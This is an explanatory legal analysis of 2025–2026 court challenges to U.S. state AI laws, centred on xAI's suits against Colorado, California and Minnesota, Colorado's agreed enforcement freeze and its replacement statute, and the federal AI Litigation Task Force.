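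Weiser had doubts about the law he was defending. He and Governor Jared Polis had both warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" of rules would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. The legislature might also replace the law before its session ended in mid-May, so a hearing that spring could have been about a law that would soon be replaced.

Nobody in the lawsuit represented the people the law was meant to protect, such as job applicants and tenants. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that delay could harm them and that it was "well past time" for the protections to begin, as quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026).

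### A promise, a stipulation and an order

The weakest commitment a state can make is a public statement. In October 2026, Weiser's office told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted to its new AI rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and that the office had not defined which violations would count.

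An attorney general's informal promise not to enforce a law can weaken a challenger's case, because a company needs a credible threat of enforcement to sue. A judge may dismiss the suit, and the company then has little protection if the attorney general later decides to enforce the law.

A filed stipulation is firmer because both sides sign it and submit it to the court, so a state that broke it would have to explain itself to the judge hearing its case. Once the judge adopts the terms in an order, a party that violates the order can be held in contempt of court, as Minnesota's attorney general was in the railroad case.

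Colorado's freeze combined statements of intention, a stipulation and a court order. In the joint motion, Weiser said he did "not intend" to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the law until the rulemaking was over. The motion also contained a stipulation, which Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung turned into an order.

In its *Minute Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado cited *String Cheese Incident*, a 2006 decision that lists what a judge should weigh before pausing a lawsuit, including the burden on each side, the interests of outsiders and the public interest. Who is likely to win is not on the list, and Chung did not apply the four-part test for a preliminary injunction.

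Federal law generally does not let a magistrate judge rule alone on a contested request for an injunction, so Chung's power to stop enforcement seems to rest on the state's consent.

### A law in trouble before xAI sued

In May 2024, Colorado enacted SB 24-205, the first state law to broadly regulate AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It required developers of "high-risk" systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unequal treatment or effects based on traits such as race or sex. It also required businesses using the systems to run risk management programs and assess the systems' impact.

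Polis signed the bill but asked legislators to simplify it. They tried and failed in the 2025 regular session. That August he called a special session, where they again could not agree on new terms. They postponed the starting date from February 2026 to June 30 instead.

In March 2026, a working group that Polis supported published a draft to repeal and replace much of the law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the draft would have eliminated bias audits, impact assessments and detailed risk management programs, relied mainly on disclosure, and postponed the law again.

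xAI sued on April 9. It argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. On the speech claim, Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explained the company's theory that developers would have to re-engineer their models' outputs to fit viewpoints the state preferred.

The U.S. Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. President Donald Trump had criticized the Colorado law in a December 2025 executive order, which also told the department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs called the department's intervention the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under that order. The department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate, because they would adjust their models by race or sex to avoid liability for unequal results. It also objected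 to an exemption for systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department filed their joint motion the same day, StateScoop reported. Chung granted a revised version three days later.

### What the replacement dropped

The legislature passed SB 26-189 by large majorities in the second week of May, and Polis signed it on May 14. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

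The new law removed the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). These were the parts of the old law that required companies to look for bias and try to prevent it.

The remaining duties mostly concern what people are told and what they can do afterward. A business must disclose that it uses an automated tool to help make an important decision. If the decision goes badly for someone, the business has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role. The person can ask the business to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, but the business has to provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Developers must give their business customers technical documentation,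 including known risks.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that the office thinks can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. Individuals cannot sue under the law, so a freeze on the attorney general stops all enforcement. In Nebraska, by contrast, private suits remained possible against companies that the attorney general could not pursue.

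### How far the lawsuit caused the rewrite

Before xAI filed its complaint, the March working group had already proposed replacing Colorado's two-year-old law and dropping its requirements for impact assessments and risk management programs. The state replaced the law within five weeks of the complaint, but the final version closely followed the group's approach, so the timing doesn't show that xAI forced the change.

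The suit may have influenced the timing of the rewrite more than its content. When StateScoop and Baker McKenzie wrote about the freeze, nobody had introduced a bill based on the working group's draft, and the session had only a few weeks left. Legislators had reached the same point in 2025 and settled for a postponement. This time the state also faced a federal lawsuit in which the Justice Department opposed it. Davis Wright Tremaine listed both the suit and the industry's long campaign among the reasons for the rewrite.

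The legislature was also under pressure because the old law would have taken effect on June 30 if legislators had done nothing. The freeze reduced that pressure, since Weiser could not have enforced the law that summer. The legislature might well have passed much the same bill without a lawsuit.

If the suit changed the law's content, it most likely did so through the duty of care, which was central to the Justice Department's argument. Baker McKenzie did not list it among the requirements the March draft would remove. Even there the evidence is thin, because a law without impact assessments or risk programs would have given companies little guidance on what reasonable care meant.

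### What the order covers

The order first canceled a scheduling conference and suspended the deadlines in the case, so xAI did not have to argue its claims and the state did not have to answer them.

It then gave xAI 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, counted from when Colorado finishes its rules implementing SB 24-205 or a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine instead counted the 28 days from the new statute, which would have made the request due by June 11, 2026. That reading is hard to reconcile with the joint motion, which delayed everything until the rules were complete. Cooper and colleagues also understood that xAI would file only after the rulemaking.

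The central clause bars Attorney General Weiser from starting enforcement, "including but not limited to the initiation of an investigation." This protects companies from investigations as well as fines, so he cannot demand documents during the freeze to prepare a case about conduct the freeze covers.

The order also applies to "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session." xAI therefore had protection from SB 26-189 before anyone knew what the bill would contain. xAI's complaint challenged the old law, and EPIC thought the new one might make some or all of the claims moot because it removed so many of the disputed provisions. According to Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, the case was still open on June 1, so the freeze still covered the new law even though xAI had not yet challenged it.

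That wording does not cover a law passed in the 2027 session, so if legislators amend SB 26-189 next year, the attorney general could argue that the new provisions are enforceable. It is less clear how the wording applies to Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the legislature passed in the same 2026 session. That act requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and prepare for conversations about suicide, and its provisions are in the same part of the state code. It probably falls outside the freeze because it adds duties on a different subject, but a chatbot company could argue that it amends SB 24-205.

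Finally, the order bars enforcement over violations that "occurred or may occur on or before 14 days after" the ruling on xAI's request. If xAI lost, the two weeks would give it time to ask a higher court for an injunction pending appeal.

In this clause, Colorado agreed never to pursue violations from the frozen period, whoever wins the case. An ordinary injunction may not give companies that protection. If a higher court reverses an injunction, it is unsettled whether the state can punish violations committed while the law was blocked. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that federal judges cannot grant immunity from state law for that period. Justice Thurgood Marshall disagreed, and the Supreme Court did not resolve the question.

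### Does it protect companies other than xAI?

Commentators disagree about whom the freeze covers. Baker McKenzie told businesses in general that they had a short-term reprieve. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado would not enforce the law until the court ruled. Cooper and colleagues described the state's commitment as covering enforcement "against xAI."

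The order's wording favors the broader reading, because it refers to violations of the law without specifying who commits them. *Trump v. CASA* does not rule out that reading, because it limits what judges can impose, and a state can agree to a broader freeze than a judge could order.

Other companies would still be in a weaker position than xAI. They did not sign the stipulation, and xAI and the state could ask the judge to change it without consulting them. Federal rules let an outsider enforce a court order, but the outsider would first have to show that the order was meant to grant it relief. Weiser said separately that he did not intend to enforce the law during the rulemaking. That statement was not limited to xAI either, but it is only a statement of intention.

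### How the rulemaking controls the end date

The length of the freeze depends partly on how fast the attorney general's office works, because xAI's deadline depends on final rules. SB 26-189 requires the office to adopt certain rules before January 1, 2027. The office published a draft on August 11, 2026, and a revised version on October 6, about two weeks later than it first planned. It held a public hearing on October 26.

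The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for views on when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision. The law applies only to tools that do. One option would cover any tool whose output has more than a trivial effect. The other would let a business argue that other information mattered much more. If software scores job applicants and a recruiter also interviews them, the first option would probably cover the software, while the second might not if the recruiter relied mainly on the interviews. Until the department chose between the options, xAI would have had trouble saying exactly what it objected to.

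Business groups asked for more time. Crenshaw proposed that the duties begin at least 12 months after the final rules. EPIC and other consumer groups wanted stronger rules.

Whether and when Colorado adopted final rules is unconfirmed. The table therefore uses assumed dates, including the assumption that xAI files on the last day allowed.

| Rules become final | xAI files | Judge rules | Last day of protected conduct |
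|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 15, 2026 | Jan. 12, 2027 | Feb. 28, 2027 (47 days later) | March 14, 2027 |
| Dec. 15, 2026 | Jan. 12, 2027 | April 12, 2027 (90 days later) | April 26, 2027 |
| March 31, 2027 | April 28, 2027 | June 14, 2027 (47 days later) | June 28, 2027 |

Even if Colorado wins, as in the first row, it can never punish a company for anything it did during the law's first 73 days. A ruling within 47 days would be faster than most first rulings in the social media and privacy challenges.

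The period for fixing violations adds to the delay. If a company broke the law on March 15, 2027, and the attorney general thought the problem could be fixed, the office could not act until at least May 14, exactly a year after Polis signed the law.

Late rules would extend the protection, as the last row shows. Lawyers do not entirely agree on whether late rules would also postpone the law itself. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) said the January 1 start depended on the attorney general finishing the rules by then. The Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives January 1 without that condition. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) also treated January 1 as the date when companies must comply.

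The freeze ends 14 days after a ruling on an injunction, so it has no set end if xAI never asks for one. The state would then probably have to ask the judge to lift the freeze.

### A new attorney general inherits the order

Weiser will not be attorney general for most of this period, because Colorado voters elected him governor on November 3, 2026 (Paul, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*, 2026). KOAA projected that Secretary of State Jena Griswold won the race to succeed him (*Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General*, 2026). Both take office in January.

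The order will bind Griswold because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, and under federal court rules a successor automatically replaces a departing official in the case. She could ask the judge to change the order, since judges can revise interim orders before a case ends. She would need a good reason, because xAI put off its request for an injunction in return for the state's promise. The clearest reason would be that the state had replaced most of the law xAI sued over.

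Weiser's informal statements do not bind her, so on her first day she could drop the October policy of concentrating on egregious violations. The order would still stop her from acting on conduct it covers. If the rules are unfinished when she takes office, she will also decide when they become final, and so when xAI's 28 days begin.

### Earlier freezes left the laws intact

In 2018 California passed a net neutrality law, SB 822, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery. The Justice Department and the providers' trade groups sued. That October, more than two months before the law was to take effect, the state agreed not to enforce it until a separate case over the repeal of federal net neutrality rules had ended.

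The delay helped California. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but rejected the Federal Communications Commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules. After a change of president, the Justice Department dropped its suit in February 2021. Later that month a judge refused to block the law, which then took effect as the legislature had written it, about two years late. The Ninth Circuit upheld the judge's decision in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

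New York's Affordable Broadband Act, passed in 2021, requires internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for about $15 a month. A judge issued an injunction blocking the law days before it was to take effect, and the Second Circuit reversed that decision in April 2024. The state then agreed not to enforce the law while the providers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices declined in December 2024, and the law took effect the next month. The injunction caused most of the delay, and the agreed freeze added less than a year.

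The freeze on New York's algorithmic pricing notice law was shorter. The law was to take effect on July 8, 2025, but the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while Judge Jed Rakoff considered the retailers' suit. Enforcement could begin on November 10, about a month after he dismissed the case.

| Law | Planned start | Enforceable from | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| California net neutrality law | Jan. 2019 | Early 2021 | The original law |
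| New York broadband price law | June 2021 | Jan. 2025 | The original law |
| New York algorithmic pricing notice | July 2025 | Nov. 2025 | The original law |
| California Design Code (agreed pause between two injunctions) | July 2024 | March 2026, in part | The original law, with several provisions blocked |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Feb. 2026, then June 2026 | Never | A narrower replacement |

Five cases are too few to show how freezes usually end, and shorter freezes may attract little notice because the judge writes no opinion. But a law can survive a freeze. In the three earlier cases that ended well for the state, the freeze lasted until a court ruled, and officials kept defending the law in the meantime.

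Colorado tied its freeze to a rulemaking that would not begin until the legislature had decided whether to replace the law, SB 24-205. The governor had wanted changes to the law since the day he signed it, and the attorney general shared his concerns. A legislature committed to the law could have left it unchanged under the same order and let the rulemaking and xAI's request go ahead.

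## Which other AI laws have been challenged, and what has the federal government added?

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has sued three states over their AI laws. Colorado agreed to a freeze, but California and Minnesota defended their laws, and trial judges in both states refused to block them. Neither refusal settled much. The California judge thought xAI might still win with better evidence, and the Minnesota judge faulted the company for suing late without deciding whether the law was likely to be valid. An appeals court has since blocked Minnesota's law.

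### California's training-data summaries

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers that offer a generative AI system to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them.

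Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law applies to free systems, covers releases going back to January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies. The law sets no penalty of its own, and a legislative committee expected in its analysis that the state would enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It claimed that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026.

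Bernal began by deciding that the summaries are probably commercial speech, in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A summary doesn't advertise anything, but the Ninth Circuit has treated some required statements as commercial because they inform people about an actual or potential transaction. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, someone choosing between AI models might want to know whether the developer had trained it on medical data.

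xAI said California was really trying to influence what Grok says by targeting biased training data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has made little use of the lenient *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising. xAI itself had argued for *Zauderer* at this step, and he was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied that test.

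Bernal thought some consumers could probably learn something useful from the summaries. He was less sure that the summaries would help with important decisions, or that the law required no more than was necessary. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing," but not that it was likely to prevail.

This reasoning is open to challenge on the burden of proof. A state normally has to justify a restriction on commercial speech. In its 2004 decision on the Child Online Protection Act, the Supreme Court found the challengers likely to win because the government had not shown that less restrictive alternatives would be less effective. Bernal instead held the gaps in the evidence against xAI. But the 2004 case involved strict scrutiny, so the Ninth Circuit could distinguish it.

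xAI's other claims were weaker. It objected that the law did not define "dataset," although it used the word without difficulty in its own complaint. It also asked whether it would have to describe systems it licensed from other developers, but it had not shown that it had any. That omission mattered because xAI was challenging the law only as applied to itself, so it had to prove its own facts.

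The trade secrets claim failed for the same reason. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified its own secrets precisely enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him complaining of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals." Companies are understandably reluctant to describe their secrets in a lawsuit, but courts can receive such evidence under seal.

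xAI has meanwhile posted a summary that names broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material. If that is enough to comply, the law probably reveals few secrets. If California demands more detail, xAI will have a more concrete injury to show a judge.

Popular AI reported that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. California calls the summaries factual product disclosures. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

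Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, argued that the decision could affect other transparency laws, because the judges may say when a required business disclosure is commercial speech and whether *Zauderer* applies outside cases of deception. They also described the Ninth Circuit as unpredictable on scientific warnings. It upheld a notice about cell phone radiation in 2019, but courts later rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because the science was in dispute. AB 2013 seems easier to defend than those warnings, since a developer can answer most of its questions from company records.

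### Minnesota's ban on fake nude images

Minnesota's HF 1606 bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original did not. Legislators passed it by a combined vote of 197 to 1, and it became law on May 7, 2026. Each violation can cost $500,000, according to the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

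xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later, when the law was three days from taking effect. It argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31. In U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), he reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the signing.

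Frank had told the two sides to discuss keeping things as they were so that he could hear the case on a normal schedule, but they could not agree. Colorado's attorney general had accepted a freeze on a law that he and the governor had doubts about, whereas Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, strongly supported the nudification ban. The ban took effect on August 1, and Frank scheduled a hearing for August 19.

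He refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, again citing xAI's delay as strong evidence that it did not face irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing these images. The Attorney General's Office cited an estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after xAI launched an image editing feature.

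Free speech cases usually depend on whether the challenger is likely to win, but Frank did not discuss whether xAI was. He considered the harm first and ruled on that alone. His approach lets a state enforce a possibly unconstitutional law because of when the challenger sued, rather than because of what the law says.

xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted its request for an injunction, according to a Reuters story carried as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI had disputed the finding that it delayed. But the story reported no reasoning from the judges, so it is unclear whether they rejected that finding or thought the ban probably violates the First Amendment. Any later ruling is unconfirmed.

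By then the state had been able to enforce the law against xAI for about two months. The company had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself, so the injunction may not protect other makers of image tools.

xAI also told the appeals court that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against creating such images of real people, and it has sued users whom it accuses of evading them. This argument could hurt as well as help. If the filters work, the ban forbids little that xAI wants to do, and Minnesota has asked Frank to dismiss the case partly for lack of standing. If they sometimes fail, the risk is considerable. At $500,000 per violation, ten images that got past the filters could cost $5 million.

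### Waiting can cost a challenger its injunction

In refusing the restraining order, Frank cited an earlier Minnesota case, *Kohls v. Ellison*. In May 2023 the state made it a crime to share certain deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images of real people) in the 90 days before an election with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had voted for the law, challenged it 16 months later.

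A trial judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026. According to the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, Kohls, who challenged the law, lacked standing because he labels his videos as parody and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. He also said the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of this, and people had reshared his fake video of Kamala Harris more than 240,000 times.

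Franson did have standing, because she had shared that video without a label, but she lost because of her delay. She argued that the delay should be counted from the 2024 amendments, but the judges said those amendments changed only the periods covered and the penalties. She also argued that there were no federal elections in 2023, although there were state and local ones.

The appeal added to the delay because both sides had agreed to pause the trial court case while it was pending. The judges noted that the case could have moved toward a final ruling during that year. Franson lost temporary protection because of her delay, but she keeps her underlying claim and can still seek a permanent injunction.

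Delay is a more convincing argument against Franson than against xAI. Franson had lived under the law for more than a year, which suggests she could tolerate it a little longer. xAI sued before the ban applied to anyone. Its late filing was unfair to the state and the court, which had only days to respond, but it is weaker evidence that the ban wouldn't harm the company.

Judges elsewhere have forgiven similar or longer waits.

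| Law | From signing to suit | Time left before the law took effect | First ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia SB 351 | About 12 months | Two months | Blocked |
| Virginia SB 854 | Six and a half months | 45 days | Blocked |
| Ohio parental notification act | About six months | 10 days | Emergency order granted |
| California AB 2013 | 15 months | 3 days | Refused because xAI had not shown it was likely to win |
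| Minnesota HF 1606 | Under three months | 5 days | Refused because of delay |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | 16 months | None; already in force | Refused because of delay |

xAI waited far longer to challenge AB 2013 than to challenge Minnesota's ban, and Bernal still assessed the merits of its claims. Of the six laws, only Minnesota's two survived the first request because of delay. The October injunction makes it harder to know how much weight the Eighth Circuit will give to delay in the next case.

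### The same video in California

Kohls had challenged California's two election deepfake laws much faster, suing over the same kind of parody on September 17, 2024, the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. One, AB 2839, restricted deceptive election content and took effect immediately. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. X Corp. later also challenged AB 2655.

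In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, about two weeks after the signing. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content, and he thought the state could answer false speech with more speech. The law allowed parody with a label, but the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025. He found that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 because that law made platforms responsible for their users' posts. He also found that AB 2839 violates the First Amendment. It is unconfirmed whether an appeal has changed either result.

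Kohls could challenge California's law because of its label rule, but Minnesota's law covers only believable fakes, so he lacked standing to challenge it. Because of his lack of standing and Franson's delay, the courts have not decided in *Kohls v. Ellison* whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. X Corp. filed a separate suit against the Minnesota law in April 2025, and its outcome is unconfirmed.

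### What the executive order can do

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, calls for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law by itself. Canceling one requires a court ruling, a valid federal regulation that overrides the state law, or an act of Congress.

The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of January 9, established it and repeated the order's three possible grounds:

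- the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce;
- existing federal regulations preempt it;
- it is "otherwise unlawful."

The third ground is broad enough to cover any legal claim, including one based on free speech. The attorney general or a designee chairs the group, which draws on the department's Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, among others. It consults the president's technology and economic advisers about which laws to challenge.

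Other agencies were supposed to support this work, but most fell behind. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom listed the missed deadlines in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws by March 11 and declare states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband funding. By the same date, the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its authority over deceptive practices overrides state laws. Neither had done so by June 22. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but it could not start until Commerce published its list.

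The missing list also affected the task force, because Commerce was supposed to refer conflicting laws to it, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* reported. The order itself criticized only one state AI law, Colorado's, which it suggested "may even force AI models to produce false results," as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. A federal proposal in July singled out the law again, two months after Colorado had replaced it, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

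### One confirmed federal case

The Colorado suit is the only challenge to a state AI law that the Justice Department is confirmed to have entered by late 2026. AI Challenge Watch lists the Minnesota nudification case as a private challenge.

In the Colorado case, the judge only approved a freeze on enforcement that the state had agreed to. Jung overstated this result by describing it as the task force's first win and writing that the court had "fully blocked" enforcement.

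The Justice Department's announcement (2026) described only an equal protection claim, which falls under "otherwise unlawful" in the order rather than either of its two specific grounds. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 may help explain the choice. It lets the attorney general intervene in a private suit over unequal treatment based on race or sex, if the case is of general public importance, but does not extend that right to free speech suits. An equal protection claim would be much harder to make against AB 2013 or Minnesota's ban, since neither law requires developers to prevent unequal results between groups.

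Jung pointed out that the department had relied on xAI to bring the Colorado suit and would have a harder time in cases it started alone. Lawsuits also challenge only one law at a time. He saw a shift toward Congress, which can override many state laws at once but had not agreed on how to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. A draft House bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state rules aimed specifically at developing AI models, but would leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

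States have continued to pass AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly ignoring the president's warning not to. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) cites National Conference of State Legislatures figures showing that legislatures enacted 280 AI-related laws in 2026 from 1,539 bills.

### Too few rulings to show a pattern

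The table covers challenges to AI laws where the result is known. It leaves out New York's algorithmic pricing notice requirement, which would add a win for the states if it counted as an AI law.

| Law | Main challenger | Result of the first request to block it | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | Kohls | Mostly blocked, Oct. 2024 | Struck down Aug. 2025 |
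| California AB 2655 (platforms and election deepfakes) | Kohls and X Corp. | No early ruling | Struck down Aug. 2025 |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | Kohls and Franson | Refused, Jan. 2025 | Enforceable; refusal upheld Feb. 2026 |
| California AB 2013 (training-data summaries) | xAI | Refused, March 2026 | Enforceable; appeal argued Nov. 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (algorithmic discrimination) | xAI | No ruling; agreed freeze, April 2026 | Replaced May 2026 |
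| Minnesota HF 1606 (fake nude images) | xAI | Refused, July 2026 | Blocked on appeal, Oct. 2026 |

AI laws appear to have fared much better in court than social media laws. Judges ruled on four initial requests to block AI laws and granted only one, while NetChoice got at least part of a law blocked in 12 of its 14 first rulings.

But two of the three refusals were about timing and did not address whether the laws were valid. Excluding them leaves one block and one refusal. If AI laws were as easy to block as the laws NetChoice challenged, two requests would still produce at least one refusal about 27% of the time (1 − (12/14)²), so the AI record is compatible with no difference between the two groups of laws.

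Even that calculation leaves out differences between the cases. NetChoice is an experienced litigant, while Kohls is an individual and xAI sued in its own name over three laws with little in common. Both refusals based on delay came from the same federal district, and the judge in the second relied on the first.

What a law restricts or requires probably matters more in court than whether it concerns AI. AB 2839 restricted political speech and lost in court, as a law against misleading election videos made without AI might have. AB 2013 requires disclosure of facts about a product and has survived so far. Minnesota's image ban is the hardest to classify, because it restricts what a tool can produce but targets images that can seriously harm the people in them.

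The number of suits is also small compared with the 280 laws enacted in 2026 alone, but the other laws aren't necessarily safe from challenge. Many AI-related laws probably require little of private companies, and companies may not yet have had reason to challenge some of the more demanding ones. None of the six laws in the table is an AI safety statute.

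## Is blocking laws early a safeguard for rights or a veto for industry?

When Minnesota's ban on fake nude images took effect in August 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tools in the state while it argued in court that the ban was unconstitutional. An appeals court blocked the ban two months later. Defenders of early court review can see xAI's restriction as a company giving up lawful speech out of fear, while critics can see it as the law working as intended.

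Defenders of blocking laws early argue that people will obey even an invalid law if the penalty for testing it is heavy enough. They add that suppressed speech cannot be restored, and that companies will waste money complying with rules that are later struck down. xAI made all these points in Minnesota. Mike Masnick of Techdirt and the ACLU of Minnesota, which had backed an earlier version of the bill, supported its free speech claim.

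Critics answer that judges must predict a law's effects before anyone has seen it work, and that voters lose years of protection when the prediction is wrong. They also say that well-funded companies choose when and where to sue. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office described xAI as a "sophisticated and well-resourced litigant" that had manufactured an emergency by waiting.

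The evidence supports giving companies an early hearing more strongly than it supports blocking laws for years.

### Obeying a law because testing it costs too much

The argument about penalties goes back to *Ex parte Young*, the Minnesota railroad dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that nobody has a right to break a law once to test it, but reasoned that a state denies people equal protection if its penalties are severe enough to intimidate them out of going to court.

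Minnesota's image ban has penalties of that kind. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* sets a maximum penalty of $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use." People shown in the images can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. xAI complained that it would be liable even if it had tried to prevent the violation. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Masnick added that the ban could cover people who edit photos of themselves.

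The maximum penalty of $500,000 per violation matters less to a giant company than to a small one. Two such penalties might put a small developer out of business. According to the state's brief, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok's images and other claims, which is enough to cover 1,000 maximum penalties.

Even so, xAI complied. It told the court that it had disabled the banned capability for Minnesota users and added location controls, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. It also reported moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from the state. That figure doesn't show how much lawful speech was lost, because some of the extra moderation may have enforced xAI's existing ban on nudifying real people.

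Other companies have stopped serving a state entirely. Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas in March 2024, before the challenge to the state's age check reached the Supreme Court. Bluesky, a small social network, blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025, days after the Court left that state's law in force. The Court later upheld Texas's age check, so a company's withdrawal is evidence that a law is burdensome but doesn't show that it is invalid.

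Heavy penalties also don't necessarily justify blocking the law itself. Morley (2022), in the Notre Dame Law Review, described Supreme Court cases after *Young* about parties who could not sue in advance but could raise their constitutional objection as a defense when the state enforced the law. Even if the objection failed, they escaped substantial liability for violations before the ruling. Limiting penalties this way would let a company test a law while the state kept enforcing it. It would do less for users, because a cautious company might still remove lawful features.

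### Losses that nobody can repay

Courts have long treated the loss of speech as irreparable harm, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, now requires more proof of harm. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed harm from a likely First Amendment violation. Later that year, the court blocked Minnesota's ban on AI nudification in a one-sentence order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell how consistently the court will apply its rule.

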